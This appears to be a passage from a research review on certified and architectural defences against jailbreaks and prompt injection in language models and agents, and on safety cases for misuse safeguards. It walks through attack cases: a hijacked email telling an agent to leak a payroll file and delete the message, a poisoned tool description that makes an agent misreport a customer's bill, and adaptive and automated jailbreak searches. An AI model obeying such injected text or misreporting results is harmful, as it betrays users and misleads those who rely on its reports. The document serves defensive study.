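Bounties and government tests measure how far particular attackers got against a classifier, but another attacker may search for longer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attack success rate was 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred.

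Researchers have looked for guarantees that do not weaken as attackers keep probing and adapting. Some cover every small change to a prompt, and others cover a whole distribution of conversations. A third approach restricts what an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as email) can do, whatever it reads. Each guarantee holds only within a stated limit and does not cover attacks outside it.

### Certificates for changes to a prompt

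The earlier work concerned image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for a method that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class a classifier chooses most often. A small change to the image barely alters the noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the method's certified accuracy was 49% against every change smaller than 0.5.

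The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach the limit of 0.5 by changing one colour value by half its range. A change of the same size spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels would alter each value by about a third of one of its 255 steps.

Such a limit does not suit text. Someone who wants a forbidden answer has no need to hide the change, and may add more words than the original request contained. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, therefore limit the number of tokens an attacker adds. Their procedure, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels any text as harmful or safe. In the simplest case, the attacker takes a harmful prompt P and adds up to d tokens at the end. The procedure then works as follows:

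1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Continue until d tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

If the attacker added seven tokens, the version with seven deletions is exactly P. The procedure therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would flag P on its own. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible 20-token endings, and 21 checks cover all of them. An attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited attempts gains nothing by searching among them.

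#### Dependence on the filter

For any harmful prompts, the guarantee is

share rejected after any addition of up to d tokens ≥ share the filter flags with nothing added

With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the right-hand side was 92% on 520 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, it was 100% on 120 prompts. An attacker whose request is among the 8% that Llama 2 misses may not need to add anything to it. By the rule of three, DistilBERT's perfect score is still compatible with missing about 2.5% of similar prompts. Both filters could do much worse on requests unlike those in AdvBench.

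#### The number of checks

The work grows quickly when the attacker may add tokens elsewhere. If up to three added tokens can be anywhere in a prompt that is 30 tokens long when it arrives, the procedure has to try every way of deleting none, one, two or three of the 30:

1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 checks

The table gives the number of checks for the same 30-token prompt under other limits.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
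|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 88 | 166 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,526 | 768,212 | about 1.05 billion |

Longer prompts require more checks, and a limit of three scattered tokens in a prompt of 1,000 would require about 167 million. In Kumar and colleagues' measurements with DistilBERT, checking a prompt took 0.32 seconds on average when the limit was two scattered tokens and 28 seconds when it was six. They knew of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, so a developer might settle for the guarantee against a single block, which takes less computation. Checking only a random sample of the versions takes even less, but it doesn't provide a certificate.

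Each check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If each of the 4,526 checks had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the procedure would reject about 99% of harmless prompts. But DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had trained on shortened versions of harmless prompts, rejected only 0.8% of harmless prompts when the limit was six scattered tokens. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster as the number of checks rose.

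#### Paraphrase

Deleting tokens can restore the original request, P, only if all its tokens are still there in the same order. If an attacker rewords P, no set of deletions can bring it back. The certificate then helps only if the filter flags the new wording, and filters have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful prompt itself to future research.

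This is a serious gap, because rewording takes little effort and many practical jailbreaks use it. Erase-and-check does remove a whole class of automated attacks that add meaningless text, as long as they stay within its limit. The residual risk from attacks outside the limit is whatever the filter misses, which the proof does not bound.

### Certificates for a distribution of conversations

An attacker can also spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking questions. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) accept that any model will give a dangerous answer in some conversation, and they bound how often this happens when conversations are drawn from a specified distribution.

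They took 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological harm and 40 involving cybercrime. Language models wrote questions that approach each goal indirectly, and Wang and colleagues kept 100 per goal. They linked questions with similar meanings and defined four ways of drawing a conversation:

- pick questions at random, each with a 20% chance of having known jailbreak text in front of it
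- follow the links from one question to the next
- follow the links and end on a question close to the harmful goal
- follow the links, usually moving closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal

For each goal and each way of drawing conversations, they sampled 50, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether any response revealed the harmful information. They used the number of harmful conversations to calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate. If k of n conversations are harmful, the lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would.

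Suppose none of the 50 conversations is harmful. The upper end is then the value of p for which

(1 − p)^50 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 7.1%

The rule of three would give 6%, because it puts the whole 5% on one side. If the true rate were 7.1%, a sample of ten conversations would have about a 52% chance of including at least one harmful one. A sample of 50 is therefore far too small to certify that a model is very safe, though it is enough to expose an unsafe one.

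The table gives the median intervals for the cybercrime goals. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Links ending near the goal | Reacting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
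| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The highest interval, for DeepSeek-R1, corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. On the chemical and biological goals, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.1–10.6% with every method Wang and colleagues used to sample conversations.

The certified rate depends heavily on the distribution. Known jailbreak text did little against Claude Sonnet 4, but following related questions towards the goal raised its interval from 2.8–20.5% to 19.5–46.7%. For DeepSeek-R1, the order was reversed. A developer who certified Claude Sonnet 4 with random questions alone would have reported an upper limit of 20.5%, even though following related questions from the same set probably succeeds more often than that.

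An adaptive attacker has no reason to draw conversations from any of these distributions. A set of 100 questions allows about nine billion different sequences of five. If only one in a million were harmful, that would still be about 9,000 sequences, and an attacker who knew one could use it every time. Even the distribution that reacts to refusals follows a fixed rule and uses a fixed set of questions, while a person can write new questions after reading the answers.

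The lower end of the interval is more informative about attackers, because anyone can copy the sampling procedure. Subject to the 95% confidence level and GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge, a lower end of 72% means that an attacker with no skill can do at least that well with a typical cybercrime goal. Like forecasts from known attacks, the method can give much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than that one is safe.

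### A malicious email and a fixed plan

In prompt injection, the attacker needs the agent to do something, so the defender can also prevent the harmful action itself, even if the injected text fools the model.

Database programmers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a form and the database treats part of it as a command. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, programmers did this by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's text, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. The database could then treat the user's text only as data. A language model has no reliable boundary of this kind between instructions and data, so the software around it has to provide the separation.

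*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a privileged agent chooses the actions and a quarantined agent with no privileges reads the untrusted material. The idea comes from operating systems, where a privileged process has access to sensitive functions and other processes can reach them only through a narrow interface.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines this separation with rules about where data may go. Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Send Dana the report she asks for in her latest message." Dana is an outside contractor, and an attacker has taken over her account. The message asks for the sales report, but it also contains hidden instructions to send the payroll file and then delete the message.

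The privileged model sees only the user's request. From it, the model writes a short program:

1. Get the latest message from Dana.
2. Extract the name of the report she asks for.
3. Fetch the file with that name.
4. Send the file to Dana's address in the contact list.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. At step 2 it passes the message to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The hidden instruction to delete the message fails because the program has no step that deletes anything, and the quarantined model's output cannot add one, even if the attacker fools the model completely.

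The attacker can still influence the value. If the quarantined model returns "payroll" as the name of the report, step 3 will fetch the payroll file and step 4 will try to send it. A fixed plan alone would not prevent this leak, so CaMeL also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. These labels follow the data through the program, and the interpreter checks them before every tool call. If only the finance department may read the payroll file, the interpreter refuses to send it to Dana.

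The guarantee does not rely on anyone noticing that the email is malicious. It holds for the attacker's thousandth message just as it does for the first, provided that the interpreter works, the labels are right and the rules forbid what the user would want forbidden. In the expression for residual risk, the design sets P to zero for forbidden actions and caps the harm H from the actions that remain possible.

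#### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking and office work, and 629 cases in which injected text is meant to divert the agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues' account of the CaMeL results, no injection within the system's threat model succeeded. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used 2.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

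A later test found a much larger loss in task completion. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 and measured an attack success rate of 0.2%, down from 62.5% without a defence. But with no attack under way, CaMeL completed only 42.5% of the tasks, against 86.0% for the undefended agent. The original test used another model, o3, which may have been better at writing the programs. Du and colleagues were also promoting a rival system, though their security figure is close to the original one.

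Completion rates under attack also need some caution. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows an AgentDojo case in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's details. No defence could complete that task, so part of any shortfall from 100% is due to the benchmark.

### What the fixed plan leaves open

The proof covers only whether the system follows its rules, which people write and can get wrong. If the company in the example let everyone read the payroll file, the interpreter would send it to Dana. The initial labels can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems usually treat the user's own input as trusted, although a user may have been tricked into pasting in an attacker's text. The deployed version of FIDES, a related system that tracks labels, treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

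Some tasks require untrusted data to influence an action. For example, if a user asks the assistant to read an email and add any meeting it requests to the calendar, the email determines whether the assistant creates an event and what the event contains. CaMeL and similar systems handle such cases by asking the user to approve the action. The attacker can then try to deceive the user, who may stop reading the approval requests after seeing many harmless ones. Narisetty and colleagues call these tasks the deepest open problem for this approach, since nobody has a principled account of which of them a system can secure.

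CaMeL's stated aims do not include preventing harm done through text alone. If the user had asked for a summary of Dana's message, the attacker could have inserted a false deadline or a fraudulent phone number, and the interpreter would have had no tool call to refuse. The user might then act on the summary.

Information can also leak through behaviour that the labels do not track. For example, whether a program stops with an error may depend on a private value, so an outsider who sees the error learns something about that value. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system. A certificate that data will not flow through permitted tool calls is therefore weaker than a certificate that no information will escape.

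### Later systems and adaptive attacks

Most work since CaMeL has tried to recover the lost flexibility. Progent (2025) lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments are permitted. Software performs the check, but a language model writes the rules and may loosen them during a task. Twin Agent (2026) keeps the privileged agent separate from the quarantined one, but gives the privileged agent short hints about material it cannot read.

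RATION, which Du and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses limits on quantities. Before a task begins, a language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum payment. The system also sets thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the tokens used, normally at the 95th percentile for earlier tasks of the same type. A program that doesn't use a language model then checks every call.

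In Du and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to process a request for a quote and send an acknowledgement to one address. The document contains instructions to email the quote to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. RATION blocks the email because the address is not the one the user gave. It later interrupts the agent when the number of calls that change something exceeds the threshold, and the agent returns to the original task.

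The explicit limits can give a hard bound on harm. If a user permits three transfers of at most $200 each, injected instructions can divert no more than $600 in that task, however persuasive they are. But the bound applies only to a single task, so an attacker who reaches 1,000 users could take up to $600,000. The bound also holds only if the language model extracted the limits correctly.

The thresholds from past behaviour are much softer. When the agent exceeds one, RATION prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. Five such interruptions would raise a threshold from ten calls to about 76. They slow a compromised agent that insists on continuing, but it is stopped only if it breaks one of the hard rules.

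Du and colleagues compared these systems on four benchmarks, three of which appear in the table below. AgentDyn contains open-ended tasks in which the agent has to change its plan based on what it finds. DTap covers 14 areas of work, and an automated red-teaming agent generated its attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of user tasks completed under attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | DTap |
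|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% / 58.2% | 53.7% / 55.1% | 38.7% / 65.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% / 42.8% | 0.2% / 1.1% | 28.4% / 58.3% |
| Twin Agent | 0.7% / 35.7% | 0.3% / 4.1% | 20.5% / 54.9% |
| Progent | 7.1% / 64.3% | 2.2% / 4.1% | 31.1% / 63.4% |
| RATION | 0.0% / 76.9% | 1.4% / 57.3% | 16.5% / 69.1% |

CaMeL's guarantee can limit how many tasks an agent completes. On AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed about one task in a hundred, presumably because it fixes the plan in advance and cannot change it in response to what the agent finds later.

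Two features of the DTap benchmark may explain much of CaMeL's 28.4% result without any failure of its guarantee. Some of the attacks aim only to change what the agent tells the user, which CaMeL does not try to prevent. Others alter the tool descriptions, which the privileged model has to trust when it writes the plan. Du and colleagues do not separate these causes, and errors in adapting CaMeL to the benchmark could also have contributed.

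#### Attackers who know the defence

All of these figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Tests of this kind also made filters look much stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They wrote injections aimed at the language model that updates Progent's rules and ran them three times against an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

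The attack success rate averaged 25.8% without a defence, 4.2% with Progent under the standard attack and 2.6% with Progent under the adaptive attack. One of the three work areas had no successful attacks even without a defence. Without that area, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes made the injections less persuasive to the agent itself, in which case the low figure partly reflects a poor attack. They tested one attack template and did not try to achieve the attacker's goal using only actions the rules allowed. The defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

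The adaptive test of RATION was stronger. Du and colleagues gave two automated attackers a description of the defence and let them revise each injection over up to 200 runs. In DTap's telecommunications tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% with the benchmark's own attacks to 12.0% with one attacker and 15.7% with the other.

All of these successes depended on altered tool descriptions. In one case, a customer asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The agent looked up the right account and received the correct figure of $75.89, but told the customer $80.00 because the tool's description contained a false billing rule that required rounding up. The call and its arguments were permitted, and RATION could not check the answer.

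Du and colleagues had assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy, so these attacks fell outside their stated limit. When they restored the descriptions from a protected copy and let both attackers optimise again, each attacker's success rate fell to 1.2%. This repair was better than blocking individual injections because it removed a whole channel of attack. But the results cover only one area of work, and the other systems faced only injections optimised against RATION, so the results don't show how CaMeL or Progent would do against an equally strong attacker who targeted them.

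### Actions and dangerous knowledge

Limits on consequences suit agents because agents do harm through actions that software can check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the simplest case: an agent without permission to write to protected data cannot delete it by itself. A program can enforce such limits without judging what text means. It can compare a recipient with a list or add up payments, and the result will be the same however the attacker phrases the injection.

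Agents also usually have a trusted user and a separate attacker. CaMeL can derive its plan from the user's request because the user is who it is meant to protect. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, that person is the attacker, and a plan that faithfully followed the request would cause harm.

Narisetty and colleagues distinguish an agent that does something harmful, which they call a failure of authorisation, from a chatbot that says something harmful, which is a failure of content. A program can stop a model from sending email without understanding any emails. But to stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent while still letting it teach chemistry, the program has to judge what the text means, which again requires a classifier that an attacker can probe.

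A bank may also be able to reverse a transfer, but nobody can take back instructions that an attacker has already read. Comparable limits on dangerous knowledge would have to apply before the conversation starts. A developer could try to leave the knowledge out of the model or give access only to people it has vetted, but either step would make the model less useful to legitimate chemists and biologists. If a general-purpose model has the knowledge and is open to the public, the developer can mostly only make a successful attack less likely or harder to carry out.

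## A safety case that counts the attacker's time and the developer's response

When a developer can make misuse harder but can't prevent it, someone has to decide how much difficulty is enough. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find may deter one attacker but barely slow another. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) points out that a red team's measurements can guide a release decision only if the developer knows what level of risk each result corresponds to.

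A safety case can make that connection. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (quoted in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). The simplest case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to help with anything dangerous. Once a model has that ability, the argument has to rest on safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out a safeguards argument for an imaginary developer.

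### The claims and the people they cover

The developer wants to show that an AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a fixed amount of expected large-scale harm. The limit could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money. Three claims support this conclusion:

- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The risk from that route stays below the limit as long as the safeguards work and the developer follows its procedures.
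- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The calculation therefore excludes experts, organised groups and governments, so the developer needs separate evidence, under the first claim, that the assistant would not help them much.

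The second claim is the hardest to support. The developer's tests must overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it, both now and one month ahead, and the developer must correct any dangerous trend within that month. The imaginary developer has refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. It retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, pays people who report them, and buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price drops to what a novice could afford.

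### From search time to expected harm

Red teamers receive a set of harmful requests, chosen by experts to represent the route to harm, and try to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The results show how many requests each red teamer got the model to fulfill in a given time. Banning red teamers would waste their time, so the developer instead adds the delay a ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get past the identity checks.

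The next step converts time into harm. Let a be the number of attempts a year and D the expected damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) be the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds. The annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attempts of every length. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and again without any assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds. (In the paper, the formula for the risk without an assistant contains the success curve for the unguarded one. This must be a misprint, since the uplift could then never be above zero.)

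Safeguards enter the model as a delay. Suppose a novice needs answers to r requests and can make use of Q answers a day. With an unguarded assistant, this takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can get three a day, the daily figure in Clymer and colleagues' example. The other numbers are invented. The safeguards delay the novice by 40 days, and the same work would take 80 days without the assistant. There are 100 attempts a year, half of the remaining novices give up every 20 days, and each one who finishes has a 1% chance of causing the harm.

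| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Guarded assistant | 60 | 12.5% | 0.125 |
| No assistant | 80 | 6.25% | 0.0625 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.4375 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.0625, so the safeguards remove about 86% of the uplift. A 60-day delay would remove all of it, because the novice would save no time by using the assistant.

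An average delay can be misleading. Suppose half of the novices find a jailbreak immediately and the other half face a delay of 80 days, so the average is still 40 days. The second group would do better working without the assistant. Expected successes rise to about 0.28 a year, and the uplift is three and a half times as large as when everyone faces a 40-day delay. The developer therefore needs the whole distribution of search times, which is why the model treats E(r) as a random variable.

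### One month to respond

Safeguards may fail suddenly after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak then removes all protection at once. The risk rose gradually, taking three months to exceed the limit, because novices who had just obtained the jailbreak still had most of their work ahead of them. A developer who responded within one month, if necessary by restricting access, would therefore have acted in time.

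Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. It starts when the developer identifies the problem rather than when the jailbreak appears, so a three-month lag leaves the developer about two months to notice. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts, although news of a jailbreak might prompt people to start trying.

A small example shows how the pieces combine. Suppose a novice who finds a jailbreak can use it until the developer repairs the weakness, and that each day of use adds the same amount to the chance of success. Then

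extra successes a year = attempts × share that finds a jailbreak × days it works × added chance per day

In this invented example, novices make 100 attempts a year, and 5% of them find a jailbreak before they give up or lose their accounts. If they can then use it for six days, and each day adds 0.1 percentage points to their chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years on average. The table changes one input at a time.

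| Change | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| 200 attempts instead of 100 | 0.06 |
| Added chance of 0.2% a day instead of 0.1% | 0.06 |
| Jailbreak works for 30 days instead of six | 0.15 |
| Jailbreak works for one day instead of six | 0.005 |
| Every novice gets a jailbreak, instead of 5% | 0.60 |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs differ only in how much they might change. The share of novices with a jailbreak has the most room to rise quickly, from 5% to 100%. Developers can at least study that share and the repair time through red teaming, but the number of attempts and the added chance of harm come mainly from expert judgement. A tenfold error in either of those two would change the result more than most improvements to the safeguards would.

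Developers can allow for such errors by choosing pessimistic values, but the overestimates multiply too. If five inputs are each twice as high as they should be, the estimate is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model.

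#### Harm that needs only a few answers

Fast repair helps only if novices have to come back for more answers, which they have reason to do when they do not yet know what will go wrong in a laboratory. As in the deterrence model, fast repair does nothing against someone who can get every answer in one afternoon. If one day's answers added the same 6% to the chance of success as 60 days of use did in the last example, there would be 100 × 5% × 6% = 0.3 extra successes a year, ten times the original figure.

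The red-team exercise relies on the same assumption. The safeguards are repaired after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, because the experts in the example judge that novices cannot use more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong, the exercise makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question, and cyberattacks are the clearest example. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours, for $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. An attacker who could match the 15.4-hour median through a jailbreak would have time for 46 such runs, one after another, within a one-month response period.

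AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore does not show that a jailbroken model could break into a well-defended company. But it does suggest that a month is far too long to take to respond to this kind of harm.

### Whether red teamers resemble attackers

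The safety case requires individual red teamers to be more competent, on average, than novices, and at least as well equipped. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and paying them a wage plus a bonus for success. The developer would drop poor performers and exclude anyone with shares in the company, who might want the safeguards to pass. A public bounty would bring in people with different ideas.

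Even a skilled red team can take longer to find a jailbreak than the fastest of many public users. Suppose one person takes 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and people succeed at random, independently and at a constant rate. If 100 people search at once, the first will succeed after about one hour on average. This matters little if that person keeps the jailbreak private, but a great deal if they publish it.

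#### Published jailbreaks

In the small example, suppose every attempt lasts 60 days, so about 16 are under way at any time. If a jailbreak appears online and works for six days, the novices making those attempts get about 99 days of use from it in total. That adds about 0.1 expected successes, more than three times as many as all the privately found jailbreaks add in a year.

Clymer and colleagues try to deal with this by continuing the evaluation after release. Red teamers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, so the estimated risk should rise soon after a jailbreak becomes available. This seems sensible for public jailbreaks, but it doesn't help with jailbreaks that circulate in closed groups the red team cannot join.

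#### Measuring help to real users

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too much on red teaming and fixed tests, and should measure how much an AI model increases real users' ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow. Such studies would estimate the difference between p(t) with an unguarded assistant and p(t) without one, which is part of the safety case's model and which red teaming does not supply.

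AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment compared with non-experts using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. This result covers only written plans, but AISI also found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

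### How long experts take

AISI's red-team timings are the closest published evidence on E(r). All are for universal jailbreaks, and the first three comparisons come from 2025 or earlier.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
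| One model, other harms against biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse, 2026 | – | 6 hours |

The seven-hour search required a new jailbreak. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models do not automatically have better safeguards. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

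The six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI had needed 10 minutes to jailbreak an earlier model for harms other than biological misuse. The longer time may mean that developers have extended strong protection to cybersecurity, but the two figures come from different tests and cannot establish a trend.

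The time an attack takes could also stay the same while both attackers and defenders improve. Davies reported that attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time the defenders improved, so a seven-hour attack on a newer system may take more skill than one of the same length on an older system.

The expert's search time still has to be converted into the time a novice would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a comparable attack. If "far longer" meant ten times, the seven-hour search would take a novice 70 hours, or about nine working days. If the delay in the first example were nine days instead of 40, it would remove only about 30% of the uplift. Bans and repairs would add to the delay, but having to find a single jailbreak that takes an expert a working day seems unlikely to stop someone prepared to work for months.

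### Cheaper searches and other models

Automation could shorten these times. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's experts using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for a biological weapon. A novice is unlikely to write such a program but could use one someone else released. AI agents that can do research might also write one on request, which would undermine the assumption that novices take much longer than experts.

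Defenders can automate their searches too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of GPU time spent searching for universal jailbreaks before release. At an assumed $2 an hour, a novice with $30,000 could afford about 2% as much. But a larger search may miss an attack that a smaller one finds. AISI's automated search against Anthropic's classifiers cost only about $330 to run.

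The cost also varies greatly between developers. The research organisation FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques to run 1,000 randomly combined attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

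| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure applies only to this search and is less than half of what a novice in the safety case might have. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer also has no reason to start with the best-protected model. If Grok 4.5 can give an equally useful answer, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 will do little to reduce total harm.

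### Weights outside the developer's control

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, can run it without the developer's classifiers or account checks. They can also cheaply train it to stop refusing, and the developer can no longer fix their copy. According to the summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

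The safety case's third claim depends on nobody outside the company being both willing and able to remove the safeguards. Stolen weights would break that claim, so companies treat protecting the weights as part of safeguarding a dangerous model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encrypting saved copies of the model among OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra.

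Open-weight models can reduce the benefit of a closed model's safeguards even if nobody steals the closed model. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Good safeguards on a closed model may therefore give society only several months to prepare. AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer".

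A developer could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this was effective for open-weight models of proteins, but that the protection might not last if someone else trained the model further.

The safety case measures uplift by comparing the world with the assistant to the world without it. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, a new assistant adds little risk even with poor safeguards. Each developer could then stay within its limit while the total risk rose, because its baseline would include the other developers' models. A limit on uplift is a reasonable test of one product, but it does not bound the combined harm from all of them.

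### Thresholds in developers' documents

OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.6 resembles part of this safety case. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain. Automated red teaming continues after release, and staff reproduce, fix and retest each reported jailbreak. OpenAI says its aim in cybersecurity is to make malicious use at scale harder, which is more modest than preventing every successful attack.

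OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It later placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology, this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. These capability thresholds determine when OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, but they don't measure how much harm may remain once the safeguards are in place.

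The GPT-5.6 system card uses the standard that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk. Anthropic similarly concludes that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. Both judgements may be fair, but neither is a figure that can be compared with an estimate from the uplift model. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the first step is to convert such verbal levels into numbers.

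Developers publish numbers for individual safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement in one safeguard, but it can't be converted into a delay for attackers without knowing the time or number of attempts each request took.

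The industry has begun to work on a common scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft method for rating jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each jailbreak receives four scores from 0 to 3:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools
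- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can use it
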